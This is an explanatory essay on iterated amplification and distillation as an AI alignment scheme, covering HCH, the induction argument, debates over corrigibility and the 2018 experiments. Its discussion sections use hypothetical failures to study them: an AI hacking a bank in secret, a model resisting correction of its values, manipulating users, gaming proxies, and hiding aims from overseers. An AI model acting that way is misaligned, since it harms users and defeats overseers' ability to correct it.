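# Iterated Amplification and Distillation: Can an AI Be Made More Capable Round by Round While Keeping Its Values?

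## The scheme and the claim made for it

Iterated amplification and distillation, usually shortened to IDA, is a proposed way of training an AI system to do things that no human can do or check, while keeping it acting in the interests of the people it works for. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, developed the idea between 2015 and 2018. In the amplification step, a person works on a task with the help of many copies of a trained model. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to produce the group's results faster and on its own. The new model then replaces the old one, and the two steps are repeated. Supporters hope that the original person's values will be preserved through every round, so that the final model is far more capable than that person but still serves the same ends.

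Christiano uses "aligned" in a fairly modest sense here. He told Daniel Filan in an interview for the AXRP podcast that he means intent alignment, in which the AI is trying to do what its user wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that books the wrong flight by mistake can be aligned, but one that books the right flight as a step towards emptying the user's bank account is not. Christiano has also aimed for a related property, corrigibility, which means that the system tries to help its user while keeping the user informed and in control.

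### The problem the scheme answers

Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing. A program can supply that signal for Go, because the rules settle who won, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, advancing a science or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to judge how well a machine performs them. An economic policy could be judged by growth several years later, but feedback that slow is of little use for training.

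A developer who faces such a task could set the model a broad objective and let it find the means. The developer might reward the model occasionally, based on final outcomes, or have it infer a person's deep, long-term values from that person's behaviour and act on them. Broad methods can find strategies that people had not thought of, but nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. In practice, the model therefore optimises a proxy, a measure that usually tracks the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to collect and roughly tracks whether a product does people good. A system that pushes hard enough on that number may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate its users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

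The alternative is to stay close to human judgement. The purest version is imitation learning, in which the model copies what an expert does. A developer can also have the model infer a person's near-term aims, or can reward each of the model's steps according to how reasonable a human finds it. These narrow methods carry less risk, though still some, because they keep the model within the range of known human behaviour. For the same reason, they limit it to roughly human ability.

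IDA aims to produce something better than the best humans by using the same narrow training methods with a different teacher. If the teacher is a person with a large staff, a faithful copy of the whole group will be better than the person alone.

### Two rounds with a personal assistant

H is the person who directs the process and whose values the scheme is supposed to preserve. Suppose H is a good personal assistant and the developers want a superhuman one.

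The developers begin by training a first model, A[0], to imitate H. A[0] reads instructions in plain English, writes emails and puts together a meeting schedule, much as H would. The example assumes that imitation brings A[0] nearly to H's level. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it works much faster than a person, and the developers can run many copies of it at once.

The first round uses both advantages. H takes on a client's affairs and delegates tasks to copies of A[0]. One copy works out the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, and a third balances the client's personal budget. Each copy returns an answer in moments, about as good as the one H would have taken longer to reach. H looks at the answers together and decides. Amplify(H, A[0]) denotes this larger system of H, many copies of A[0], and aids such as an external memory.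 It takes much more time and computation than a single copy of A[0], but makes much better decisions.

Distillation trains a new model, A[1], to give in one quick pass the results that Amplify(H, A[0]) reached by its slow division of labour. The amplified system takes over H's former role as overseer, supplying the training signal. The developers again use narrow methods, so that A[1] picks up no behaviour that its overseer did not show. A[1] need not reach the results by the same steps. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't, and they count this as a strength, since a model that treats a problem as a whole can be far more efficient than one that solves the pieces separately.

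In the second round, H works with copies of A[1]. Each copy performs about as well as H did with copies of A[0], so H can delegate larger tasks, such as the client's whole calendar to one copy and all of the client's finances to another. Amplify(H, A[1]) should therefore outperform A[1], just as Amplify(H, A[0]) outperformed A[0], and it becomes the overseer for A[2].

The procedure fits in a few lines:

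```
A[0] = Distill(H)
for n = 0, 1, 2, ...
    A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))
```

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, by Stuart Armstrong, also reduces the scheme to the last line before criticising it. H appears in that line in every round, but does nearly all the work at the start and mostly coordinates later. When the models are good enough, H might even delegate the question of how to divide the task. Separating the process into rounds makes it easier to think about, but in the version that Christiano and colleagues built, amplification and distillation run side by side. The group is always modestly better than the model alone, and the model is continually trained to match the group as the group improves.

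*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example of amplification, using a hypothetical question-answering system that cannot say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person can now answer that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, the person and the system have answered a question that the system could not answer directly, and the question and answer can be added to the training data for the next system.

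### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, already used a loop of this shape. It learned to play Go from random play, without any record of human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs p, a set of probabilities over the possible moves, and v, an estimate of which player will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game. The search uses p to choose which continuations to follow and v to evaluate the positions it reaches. It usually selects a much stronger move than p alone would.

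Training then moves p towards the result of the search, and v towards the actual winner of the game. The next search starts from a better p and so finds even better moves, which become the new target for p. If this goes on long enough, the loop approaches a fixed point, where the search no longer changes the probabilities it started with.

Tree search therefore plays the part of amplification, and training p to predict the outcome of the search plays the part of distillation. Christiano (2017) drew this parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Ordinary reinforcement learning, he argued, needs a reward function, and it is not clear where anyone would get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero is built around an operator that takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and returns a better one. If someone could find an operator that improves a policy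 and also preserves its alignment, the same loop would produce policies that are both powerful and aligned. He did not think tree search was that operator, because it would not preserve alignment when used to pursue a simple goal in the real world. He thought that letting an already well-meaning policy think for longer might preserve it.

The analogy breaks down because Go has an external score and IDA does not. Somebody wins every game of Go, even if both sides play at random, and that result keeps v tied to the facts. In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues call the lack of an external objective the key difference between IDA and Expert Iteration, a closely related training method in which a search algorithm acts as the expert. IDA's objective is only implicit in how H coordinates the copies and combines their answers to the subquestions, which usually involves value judgements as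 well as facts. This is why H has to stay involved, whereas AlphaGo Zero can run its fixed search algorithm without anyone present.

Christiano sees the missing score as partly intentional, since the model is supposed to learn the goal while it becomes competent, without anyone having to write the goal down first. But when a reader of the 2017 post observed that AlphaGo Zero is kept from drifting away from reality because its games have real winners, he agreed that the program is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

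### The claim as an induction

The claim that IDA keeps a model aligned has the form of a proof by induction:

1. A[0] is aligned with H.
2. If A[n] is aligned, then Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned.
3. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, then A[n+1] is aligned.

It follows that every A[n] is aligned, however large n becomes and however capable the model.

The first premise rests on imitation, since A[0] is trained by the most cautious method available to copy an agent who has the right values by definition. For the second premise, supporters point out that each copy still acts in each decision as a trustworthy human assistant would, and that H decides what to do with the results. Calling an aligned model many times should not by itself create an aim that neither H nor the model had. The premise is slightly weaker than this, requiring only that some way of organising the copies reliably avoids introducing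 such an aim.

The third premise requires the new model to behave as its overseer would have, not just to perform well on average. It must not acquire aims of its own or lose any important part of what the overseer values. This is supposed to be achievable because the developers use only narrow methods and the overseer is always more capable than the model it trains. A[n+1] is a compressed and somewhat weaker version of its overseer, Amplify(H, A[n]), so it should have trouble deceiving that overseer. An unaided human supervising a superhuman model would not have this advantage, which is a large part of the case for increasing capability in small steps.

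The induction covers only alignment, so a sequence of models could stay perfectly aligned without ever becoming more capable. The scheme therefore needs a separate condition on capability, which has two parts. First, there must be some threshold of general ability above which a person with unlimited time and memory, who can delegate to assistants of similar intelligence, can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Second, at least some human experts must already be above that threshold, which means they can work out for themselves how to keep improving by using their assistants and tools. These conditions, together with the two on amplification and distillation, seem necessary for the scheme to work but are probably not sufficient.

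Christiano's 2016 post states the question of capability more exactly. Here A⁺ is the amplification of a policy A, and one policy is at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is *reachable* from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and the amplification of each policy in the chain is at least as good as the next policy. This definition allows a distilled model to fall somewhat short of its overseer. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from the trivial policy that does nothing. If some are not, there is an *obstruction*, meaning that the policies divide into a lower and an upper group, and no amplification of a policy in the lower group is as good as any policy in the upper group.

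Christiano also wants the result to compete with systems that other developers train without such precautions, because people may otherwise use those. Running costs should not prevent this, since the finished model is an ordinary neural network that was trained in an unusual way. The cost of the training is less certain.

### Where the rounds lead: HCH

If every distillation were perfect, each model would stand in for a team of copies of H, and the team would grow with each round. As a rough count, if H consults k copies of the current model in each round, A[0] stands in for one person, A[1] for H and k assistants, or 1 + k people, and A[2] for 1 + k + k² people. In general, A[n] stands in for (kⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1) people. With ten copies a round, the team has 1,111 people after three rounds and more than a million after six. Christiano and colleagues describe the hoped-for end state as a model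 that approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

Taken to infinity, this organisation is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". The definition refers to itself in the same way:

HCH(Q) = the answer H gives to question Q when H may put further questions to HCH.

The recursion expands into an unlimited tree of copies of one person. The person at the top receives a question, breaks it up and passes the pieces down to copies, who do the same until the pieces are small enough to answer directly. The answers then travel back up, and each person combines the ones they receive.

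*Capability amplification* gives a short derivation of why repeated amplification should lead to something like HCH. It starts with the policy that does nothing, written ∅. The amplified policy ∅⁺ uses only H, since ∅ contributes nothing. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, a procedure that uses H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ is itself built from H, ∅⁺⁺ can be rewritten as a procedure that uses H alone, and the same substitution works at every later step. Under some simple mathematical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, which Christiano says is very similar to HCH. The fixed point has a short description in terms of H, but nobody could compute it, because the computation required grows exponentially with each step.

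In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) derives HCH from a version of the scheme he calls imitative amplification, in which developers repeatedly train a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. If M ever matched Amp(M) exactly, further training would change nothing, and that fixed point is HCH. Hubinger notes that this holds only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A commenter on Christiano's post *Humans consulting HCH* pointed out that one can define a sequence of trained predictors, each learning to predict the output of the one before, and take HCH for that predictor as the limit, but that no real project reaches this limit because every step needs its own training process.

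HCH is still useful because it turns a question about machine learning into one about people. Hubinger argues that imitative amplification aims at a good target only if HCH itself is aligned, and that this depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow. He sees reason for hope because the tree consists entirely of humans whose conduct the designers can influence. HCH is the limit of the process when each round trains the new model by imitation. Training each new model to maximise the overseer's evaluation instead leads to a different limit.

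### A template with open slots

Christiano's 2016 post on capability amplification mentions that he had earlier called the process "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", but had found both terms too broad. He explains there that he was dissatisfied with the other ways of saying what a powerful AI should do. Imitating humans is not enough if we want the system to improve on human abilities. Simple goals, such as minimising the probability that a bridge falls down, leave out most of what matters, and stating our real goals precisely would be a massive project. So he proposed defining a transformation that turns any policy into a better one, instead of defining a good policy.

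In October 2016 he thought capability amplification was less tractable than the other problems he had set out, and better suited to philosophically inclined researchers than to machine-learning researchers. A year later, with AlphaGo Zero as a working example of the loop, he called designing alignment-preserving amplification "a tractable problem today" and suggested that researchers could study it in existing machine learning or in groups of people.

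Christiano offered a general outline, not a finished algorithm. In his introduction to *Iterated Amplification*, his collection of posts on the subject, he writes that the core post sets out a frame into which one can substitute arbitrary algorithms. Amplify and Distill are slots in that frame. A group that wanted to run the scheme would have to decide which tasks the model should learn, how H and the copies should work together, and how the new model should learn from what they produce. In the 2018 paper, the tasks are answering questions, including the subquestions that come up on the way. H delegates to the copies by posing a series of subquestions, then composes an answer from the replies. The new model there learns by supervised learning, which means predicting the group's output. Christiano and colleagues name alternatives to supervised learning, among them using the amplified system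 to define a reward that the new model then maximises, and they suspect that many important applications would need this reward-based version.

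## Deciding what must stay the same from round to round

An inductive argument covers only the property it is stated for, and "aligned" is too vague to serve as that property. In discussions of IDA, "aligned" has meant that a model has H's values, that it is corrigible, or that nothing inside it is searching for harmful results. Developers have to pick one of these meanings, and their choice determines what they must train into A[0], what they must check for in each later model, and how much damage a small mistake will do.

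### Copying H's values

The most obvious thing to preserve is what H cares about. A[0] would then have to have all of H's preferences, with the same relative weights.

Success is hard to define. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2018 that human preferences are incomplete, contradictory and easy to manipulate. If H values friendship but has never worked out what friendship consists of, A[0] has nothing definite to copy. Comparing the model's choices with H's in thousands of cases might not reveal a difference, because two sets of values can agree in every ordinary case and differ in unusual ones. Christiano's post *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and one commenter there objected that a world with very powerful AI is itself an unusual case. Even the first round might lose what matters,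 and no easy test would detect the loss.

An error in values also tends to last. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano observes that an agent will generally prefer to build agents that share its preferences. Suppose A[3] cares about a client's savings slightly more than the client does. It will want A[4] to care just as much. Judged by its own values, it gains nothing from a repair, and it may even obstruct one. Christiano thinks that if an agent accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term values it shares with its overseer, a slight divergence in those values would make the two adversaries.

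### Safe only because it is weak

A developer might settle for good behaviour instead, and call A[n] aligned if it acts in people's interests. Armstrong objected that almost every AI system does so only in certain circumstances and at certain levels of power. One of his examples is a spam filter, which is aligned as long as it cannot influence the sending or receiving of messages. Suppose developers trained the filter to catch as large a share of spam as possible. If it could only label messages, it could raise that share only by labelling them well. If it could also send messages, the same aim would become harmful, because the filter could raise the share by sending out crude spam and catching it.

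Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among, as a stand-in for its power. He agrees that developers can probably find a process that meets the weaker of these two conditions, but IDA needs the stronger one:

```
Weaker:    if A[n]   is aligned on T[n]   using P[n],
           then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n]   using P[n]

Stronger:  if A[n]   is aligned on T[n]   using P[n],
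           then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1]
```

With the weaker condition, the argument works for only one round. If A[0] is aligned on T[0] using P[0], then so is A[1]. But the next step requires A[1] to be aligned on T[1] using P[1], and nobody has established that. Even if developers could show that good behaviour on any fixed set of tasks survives every round, they would know only that A[50] can safely do A[0]'s old tasks, such as ordering lunch, with A[0]'s old means, when they would be building A[50] to do more than that.

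One of Armstrong's readers gave a numerical example. Suppose an AI doesn't care how much energy it uses. This flaw makes no difference to anyone at the start, when the AI uses one watt, but its energy use grows tenfold with each round of self-improvement. After ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations. After nineteen it uses 10 billion gigawatts, more than fifty times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

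Delegation makes this harder because a copy of A[n] sees only its own piece of the work. Suppose H asks a copy to drive someone to an important meeting. To decide whether it may run over a pigeon on the way, the copy must know whether the bird is one of a city's surplus pigeons or the last male passenger pigeon. Armstrong argued that sending every copy the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. For any complicated task, writing out every trade-off in advance would be as hard as building a fully trustworthy AI.

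When Armstrong discussed the objection with Christiano, Christiano confirmed that he meant a stronger property. An aligned A[n] takes no unaligned actions, and it also assesses its more capable successor's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's tendency to do the same for the model after it. This property does carry through an induction, because its definition includes the step from one model to the next. Armstrong found it much less intuitive, because H has to ensure at the start that A[0] behaves well, that A[0] will judge A[1] well, that A[1] will judge A[2] well, and so on through models that H cannot follow.

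He expected any definition of alignment to end in one of four ways:

- It does not carry over from one round to the next.
- It already contains a complete account of what is good for people, so the induction works but adds nothing.
- It carries over but is too narrow to make a powerful AI safe.
- It carries over and the result is safe, but only one or two of the rounds were needed.

He thought the last of these was the least likely. A commenter replied that the list suits models that each maximise a simple utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). A model might instead want to help people, realise that it doesn't know how best to do so, and ask them. It could go through many rounds without a settled view of what was best, and would defer to people in each one.

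### Corrigibility as the thing passed on

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, with pointing out that Armstrong's first criticism had left out corrigibility. Dai explained that each model tries to help its user and keep the user in control, and does not need to hold H's values. A[0] learns this attitude from H. Once a later model is capable enough, it can find out what its user values, and that user need not be H.

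Eric Langlois, whose criticism won part of Christiano's prize, asked why corrigibility could not count as one of H's values. If it did, he argued, anyone who could preserve it through distillation could distil it from H into a powerful agent with no rounds in between. A reply in the same thread agreed that amplification can be skipped if such an agent can be trained without a more powerful one to start from.

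Christiano's corrigible AI also helps its users find out whether they built the right AI and helps them fix any mistakes. Corrigibility is an attitude towards the user, so its definition does not depend on T[n] or P[n]. A[n+1] can take on larger tasks with more options and still have the attitude that A[n] had.

He expects it to come from training what he calls act-based agents, which consider the overseer's short-term preferences about each action. Those preferences include being able to correct the AI, so the agent turns off when the overseer presses the button. If it considers an action because the action would mislead the overseer, it should easily predict that the overseer would object. Christiano argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than devising the deception. An agent that can predict these objections today should therefore predict them at least as well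 when it is smarter.

Christiano argues that a corrigible agent can tolerate some error in its knowledge of what the client wants. Suppose A[3] is corrigible but still overestimates how much the client cares about savings. It aims to give A[4] the client's actual preferences rather than its own guess at them. Even with only a rough idea of those preferences, it can tell that the client would want that idea improved, so it has a reason to ask and to accept the answer. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, a large region of starting points from which correction leads to the same acceptable result. He compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep does no lasting harm. His post leaves open the quantitative question of how fast the corrections would have to work to keep up with new errors.

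The argument is also meant to cover amplification. A group of copies may drift in its values, but it will keep trying to notice and manage the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility. This lets Christiano treat corrigibility as something a model either has or lacks, which makes it much better suited to an induction than a quantity that shrinks a little each round.

Christiano describes the argument as "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin. He gave about 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and use in their analysis. He also grants that learned corrigibility can fail in the ways any learned behaviour can, for instance on unfamiliar inputs. Dai warned that the advantage over values might not be real, because learning corrigibility could be just as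 hard and as sensitive to error. His *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether human values might have a broad basin too.

Christiano's post also answers an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky feared that an AI could seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered its principle of corrigibility. Armstrong's objection is similar, except that the change comes from new options rather than greater understanding. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the model reasons, rather than being an explicit principle it could reconsider. He offered intuitions but no experiment to support this prediction about how future models will work internally.

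### Learning it in small pieces

In one version of IDA, the overseer sees only small pieces of each task, because a long or unusual input might contain something that confuses or manipulates the person reading it. Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) argues that this precaution could remove what the developers want to copy. For example, a good translator knows far more about a language than she can explain, but she can't use most of that knowledge if she sees single words instead of whole sentences.

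Dai thought the same was true of being helpful. When he tries to be corrigible, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about people and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and, above all, the user's control. He cannot explain how he does most of this. A model that learned only from answers to small questions would take requests too literally and often fail to notice when a sentence had two meanings. It could try to learn the missing skills from other people, but long exchanges might corrupt those people, and short ones would leave out what it needed to know.

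The discussion centered on an example in which a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI secretly hacks into a bank because it has not understood that the user would think this wrong. Dai called this a failure of corrigibility, while Christiano called it a failure of competence. Christiano thought the AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret *because* the user would otherwise have corrected it, or if it weakened the usual ways of getting the user's feedback. An AI has to do something deliberate to fail in those ways, so he thought developers could more plausibly rule them out.

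Christiano then said he hoped to find a core of reasoning that, as amplification makes it stronger, does no incorrigible optimisation and gets better at modelling its user. He was not optimistic about finding a core that was already good at modelling people. Dai concluded that he had misread Christiano's term and added a note to his post saying so. Christiano replied that the post was a reasonable response to what he had published, and awarded it $5,000, half of the prize money.

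The clarification makes the property easier to preserve but also weaker. Dai argued that an AI that models people worse than an ordinary human assistant does will either turn down most requests or make more mistakes than the assistant would. Christiano did not think such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous than the assistant, since other factors reduce the danger. But only the AI's competence, not corrigibility in his sense, stops the bank from being hacked, and the induction does not cover competence.

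### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong's second criticism is about what it means to keep someone in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks his valet for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through all of them. The valet would be manipulating him by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, but not by picking a representative selection.

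Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also enjoys flattery and would admit it if coaxed. Should the valet coax him? If the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers it, which version of him should be in control? If he wants to give to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, almost anything the valet teaches him will shape what he comes to want.

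Forbidding methods such as threats and lies does not settle these cases, because an AI might be able to convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concludes that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, which means comparing what the person ends up valuing with what they should have ended up valuing. An AI that can make this comparison has already mostly identified human values, and could simply pursue them. He still sees a use for weaker forms of corrigibility as "training wheels" while people work out what AI should value.

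Christiano answered that a definition could look at what the AI is trying to do. The user can ask what it wants to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe X, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it lies, further questions will probably reveal an inconsistency, unless it has prepared an elaborate set of lies. The test therefore separates two very different kinds of AI, with few cases in between. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, applied the same idea to the charity case. An AI may steer the billionaire towards administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not because this would make the charities easier for the AI to compare.

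Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but pointed out that a valet manipulating a billionaire could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will. Dai raised a harder case, in which the AI is completely honest. It thinks the user should consider a moral claim, offers to set out the arguments on both sides, and unknowingly gives too much weight to one type of argument. The user could ask any number of questions, get honest answers, and still come to believe something false.

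Dai then asked which user the AI should defer to. If it is the user as he was at the start, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pulls the AI back towards beliefs that the user no longer holds. If it is the user as he is now, the basin exists, but the AI can move it. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted AI to influence people's values only in ways that they want, and did not claim that it would keep them from moral error. Dai replied that small mistakes about what influence people want could compound, and that many people have no clear idea how they want their values to change. They agreed that this problem was separate from corrigibility, but Christiano gave it a much lower priority.

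### Keeping out harmful optimisation

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's broader criticism relies on a still narrower property, the absence of problematic internal optimisation. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) pointed out that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned. Good people could carry out the individual steps of a huge computation without understanding what it does, so their goodness would not affect the result. Christiano agreed, but said his argument had never depended on aligned parts making an aligned whole. He argued that specific optimisation pressures cause misalignment. He would start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no such optimisation, and repeat.

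The discussion of Dai's post shows how easily harmful optimisation can arise. Suppose one copy estimates the user's values, V, and the next works out which behaviour is best according to V. The second copy will search for whatever scores highest on an estimate that is partly wrong, and it will treat correction by the user as an obstacle. Christiano would instead ask it what we should do, given that V is our best guess at the user's values. An agent that treats V as a guess has a reason to check it. Even a request for the fastest way to make toast should require that the method be corrigible, or also ask for its drawbacks.

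Good results are not enough to show that a model has this property. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and confirm that it works, but it is much harder to confirm that its author optimised it for nothing else. The program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano accepts this and relies on a more capable overseer with access to the model's internal workings to detect unwanted aims.

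Whether a small error matters depends on its kind. Christiano expects imperfect models to "mess up all over the place" and wants a scheme in which a loss of ability does not break alignment. Yudkowsky agreed that a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him except five IQ points less intelligent would be fairly safe. But if developers know only that people cannot tell the copy from the original, they have no protection against anything people cannot detect. A loss of ability only lowers performance, whereas a small hidden aim violates the property that must stay the same, and that property does not include a desire to be corrected that might fix the error.

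### Choosing A[0]

The property also determines who H should be and how H should act during training. Christiano notes that an AI trained to imitate someone who is just trying to get what they want would not be corrigible. H therefore has to act as a conscientious assistant who defers to a user and explains their own actions, even when H thinks H knows better. Dai pointed out to Armstrong that a religious fanatic in the role would ruin the scheme. Developers have to assume something about H that no earlier round has checked. One of Armstrong's readers joked that H is really A[-1] and H's parents are A[-2], so the induction has no valid starting point.

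Developers also have to decide how capable A[0] should be. Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be harder to build a program that plays Go indistinguishably from the master Shusaku than one that beats him. A model that imitated H perfectly would already have to be extremely powerful, and developers would need to trust it before the first round. Christiano agrees that they cannot rely on perfect imitation, so his A[0] is weaker and makes mistakes. But it cannot be too weak, because he also says a model needs a certain level of competence to be in the basin at all. A[0] must understand people well enough to know what it means to keep them in control, and be simple enough for its developers to check that it has no other aims. Nobody in these exchanges says what that level is or shows that one model can meet both conditions.

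### The version that survives

The induction fails outright if the property that must stay the same is H's values or good behaviour. An induction on H's values requires A[0] to have a complete and correct copy of them, and developers who had such a copy would hardly need the induction. An induction on good behaviour stops working at the first new task. Broad corrigibility, meaning skilled help that keeps users informed and in charge, is too much to require of an early model if Dai is right about how little it can learn from small pieces.

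What is left is a narrow form of corrigibility, which combines Christiano's answers to Dai and Yudkowsky:

*Whatever its task and whatever means it has, A[n] does not choose actions because they would mislead its user or weaken the user's ability to correct it.*

Because this property covers every task and every means, the conclusion of each step is exactly what the next step assumes, and Armstrong's objection to the logic no longer applies. This generality also makes the property hard to confirm. Developers can observe A[n] only on tasks they can set and with means they are willing to give it, so they must infer how it would behave otherwise from how it was trained or what they can see inside it.

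*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique, illustrates this point with a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find, but they need a theory of storms and wear to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers test an AI while it has little control and has not yet thought much about improving itself. They will soon fix the visible faults and then have no evidence about the ones that would appear later. The critique concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from its author's attempts to imagine hidden faults in different designs, so it deserves less confidence than the argument about testing, which applies to any version of the induction.

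Some recent work defines parts of the property more precisely. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes requested through designated channels, without performing worse. This is narrower than Christiano's property, since an agent could accept every such change and still mislead people about whether to request one. Max Harms, a researcher who wants developers to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, has developed a theoretical framework for doing so. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with him, essentially no one has yet tested the idea with training runs or benchmarks.

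## Amplification: building a stronger system out of copies

For amplification to work, H and the copies of A[n] must together outperform a single copy, and the group must keep the property that A[n] had. Most experiments have tested the first requirement, while the main theoretical objection concerns the second.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, H poses subquestions one at a time, so later ones can depend on earlier answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers the original question. Each copy works on its own subquestion and doesn't know why H asked it.

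Suppose H has to compare two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Whoever answers the question about cost could split it into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and could estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. H then combines the answers, which requires value judgements, such as how much disruption a shorter journey is worth.

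In any one round, only H splits the question. A copy that H asks about construction costs answers directly, because earlier rounds have trained it on such questions. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel.

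### Computing a high power of a permutation

The clearest worked case comes from the 2018 experiments. A permutation, σ, is a rule that rearranges a set of items, so that each item moves to one place and no two items move to the same place. σ^k(x) is where item x ends up after k applications of the rule. H answers questions about high powers by asking about powers half as large:

```
σ^(2k)(x)   = σ^k(σ^k(x))
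σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))
```

Take a small permutation that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, and 5 back to 1. Someone asks H for σ^13(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H proceeds as follows:

1. H asks a copy for σ^6(1), and the copy answers 4.
2. H asks another copy for σ^6(4), and that copy answers 7.
3. H looks up σ(7) in the data, finds 2, and gives 2 as the answer.

The answer is easy to check because five applications bring 1 back to itself. Thirteen applications therefore have the same effect as three, which take 1 to 4, then to 7, then to 2.

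The lookup in the last step is a primitive question, meaning one that the system answers correctly from the data without using the model. Nobody showed the copies a correct value of σ^6. They learned to compute sixth powers from earlier groups, which did it by combining two third powers, and H can work out a third power alone with three lookups.

The rule saves no work if H applies it all the way down, because σ^63(x) then expands into 63 lookups, as many as applying σ one step at a time. Training saves the work by replacing the whole lower part of the tree with one quick answer from a trained copy, so H needs two calls and at most one lookup, however high the power.

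### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five tasks of this kind. The last column shows how many times they consulted the decomposer, the program used in place of H.

| Task | Question | How the decomposer splits it | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications? | Ask for half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Ask for the two variables in its definition, then look up the function that combines them | 6,000 |
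| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y through a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

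The researchers wrote a program for each way of splitting questions into subquestions, so no person took part. These programs answered only a small share of the questions. The researchers trained a second model, H', to imitate the programs' choices of subquestions and their final answers. H' and copies of the main model then answered many new questions together, and the main model learned to predict their answers.

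This arrangement kept the number of queries low, because H' only had to learn how to split a question and combine the results. The researchers also trained models on correct answers by ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples. At one minute each, a person would need 400 hours for 24,000 queries and more than eighty years of full-time work for ten million examples.

The amplified training solved all five tasks, with at most a modest increase in training steps. It took about twice as much computation per question, because the group had to produce each answer before the model could learn from it. The researchers had hoped only to match supervised learning while using less information, and they largely did.

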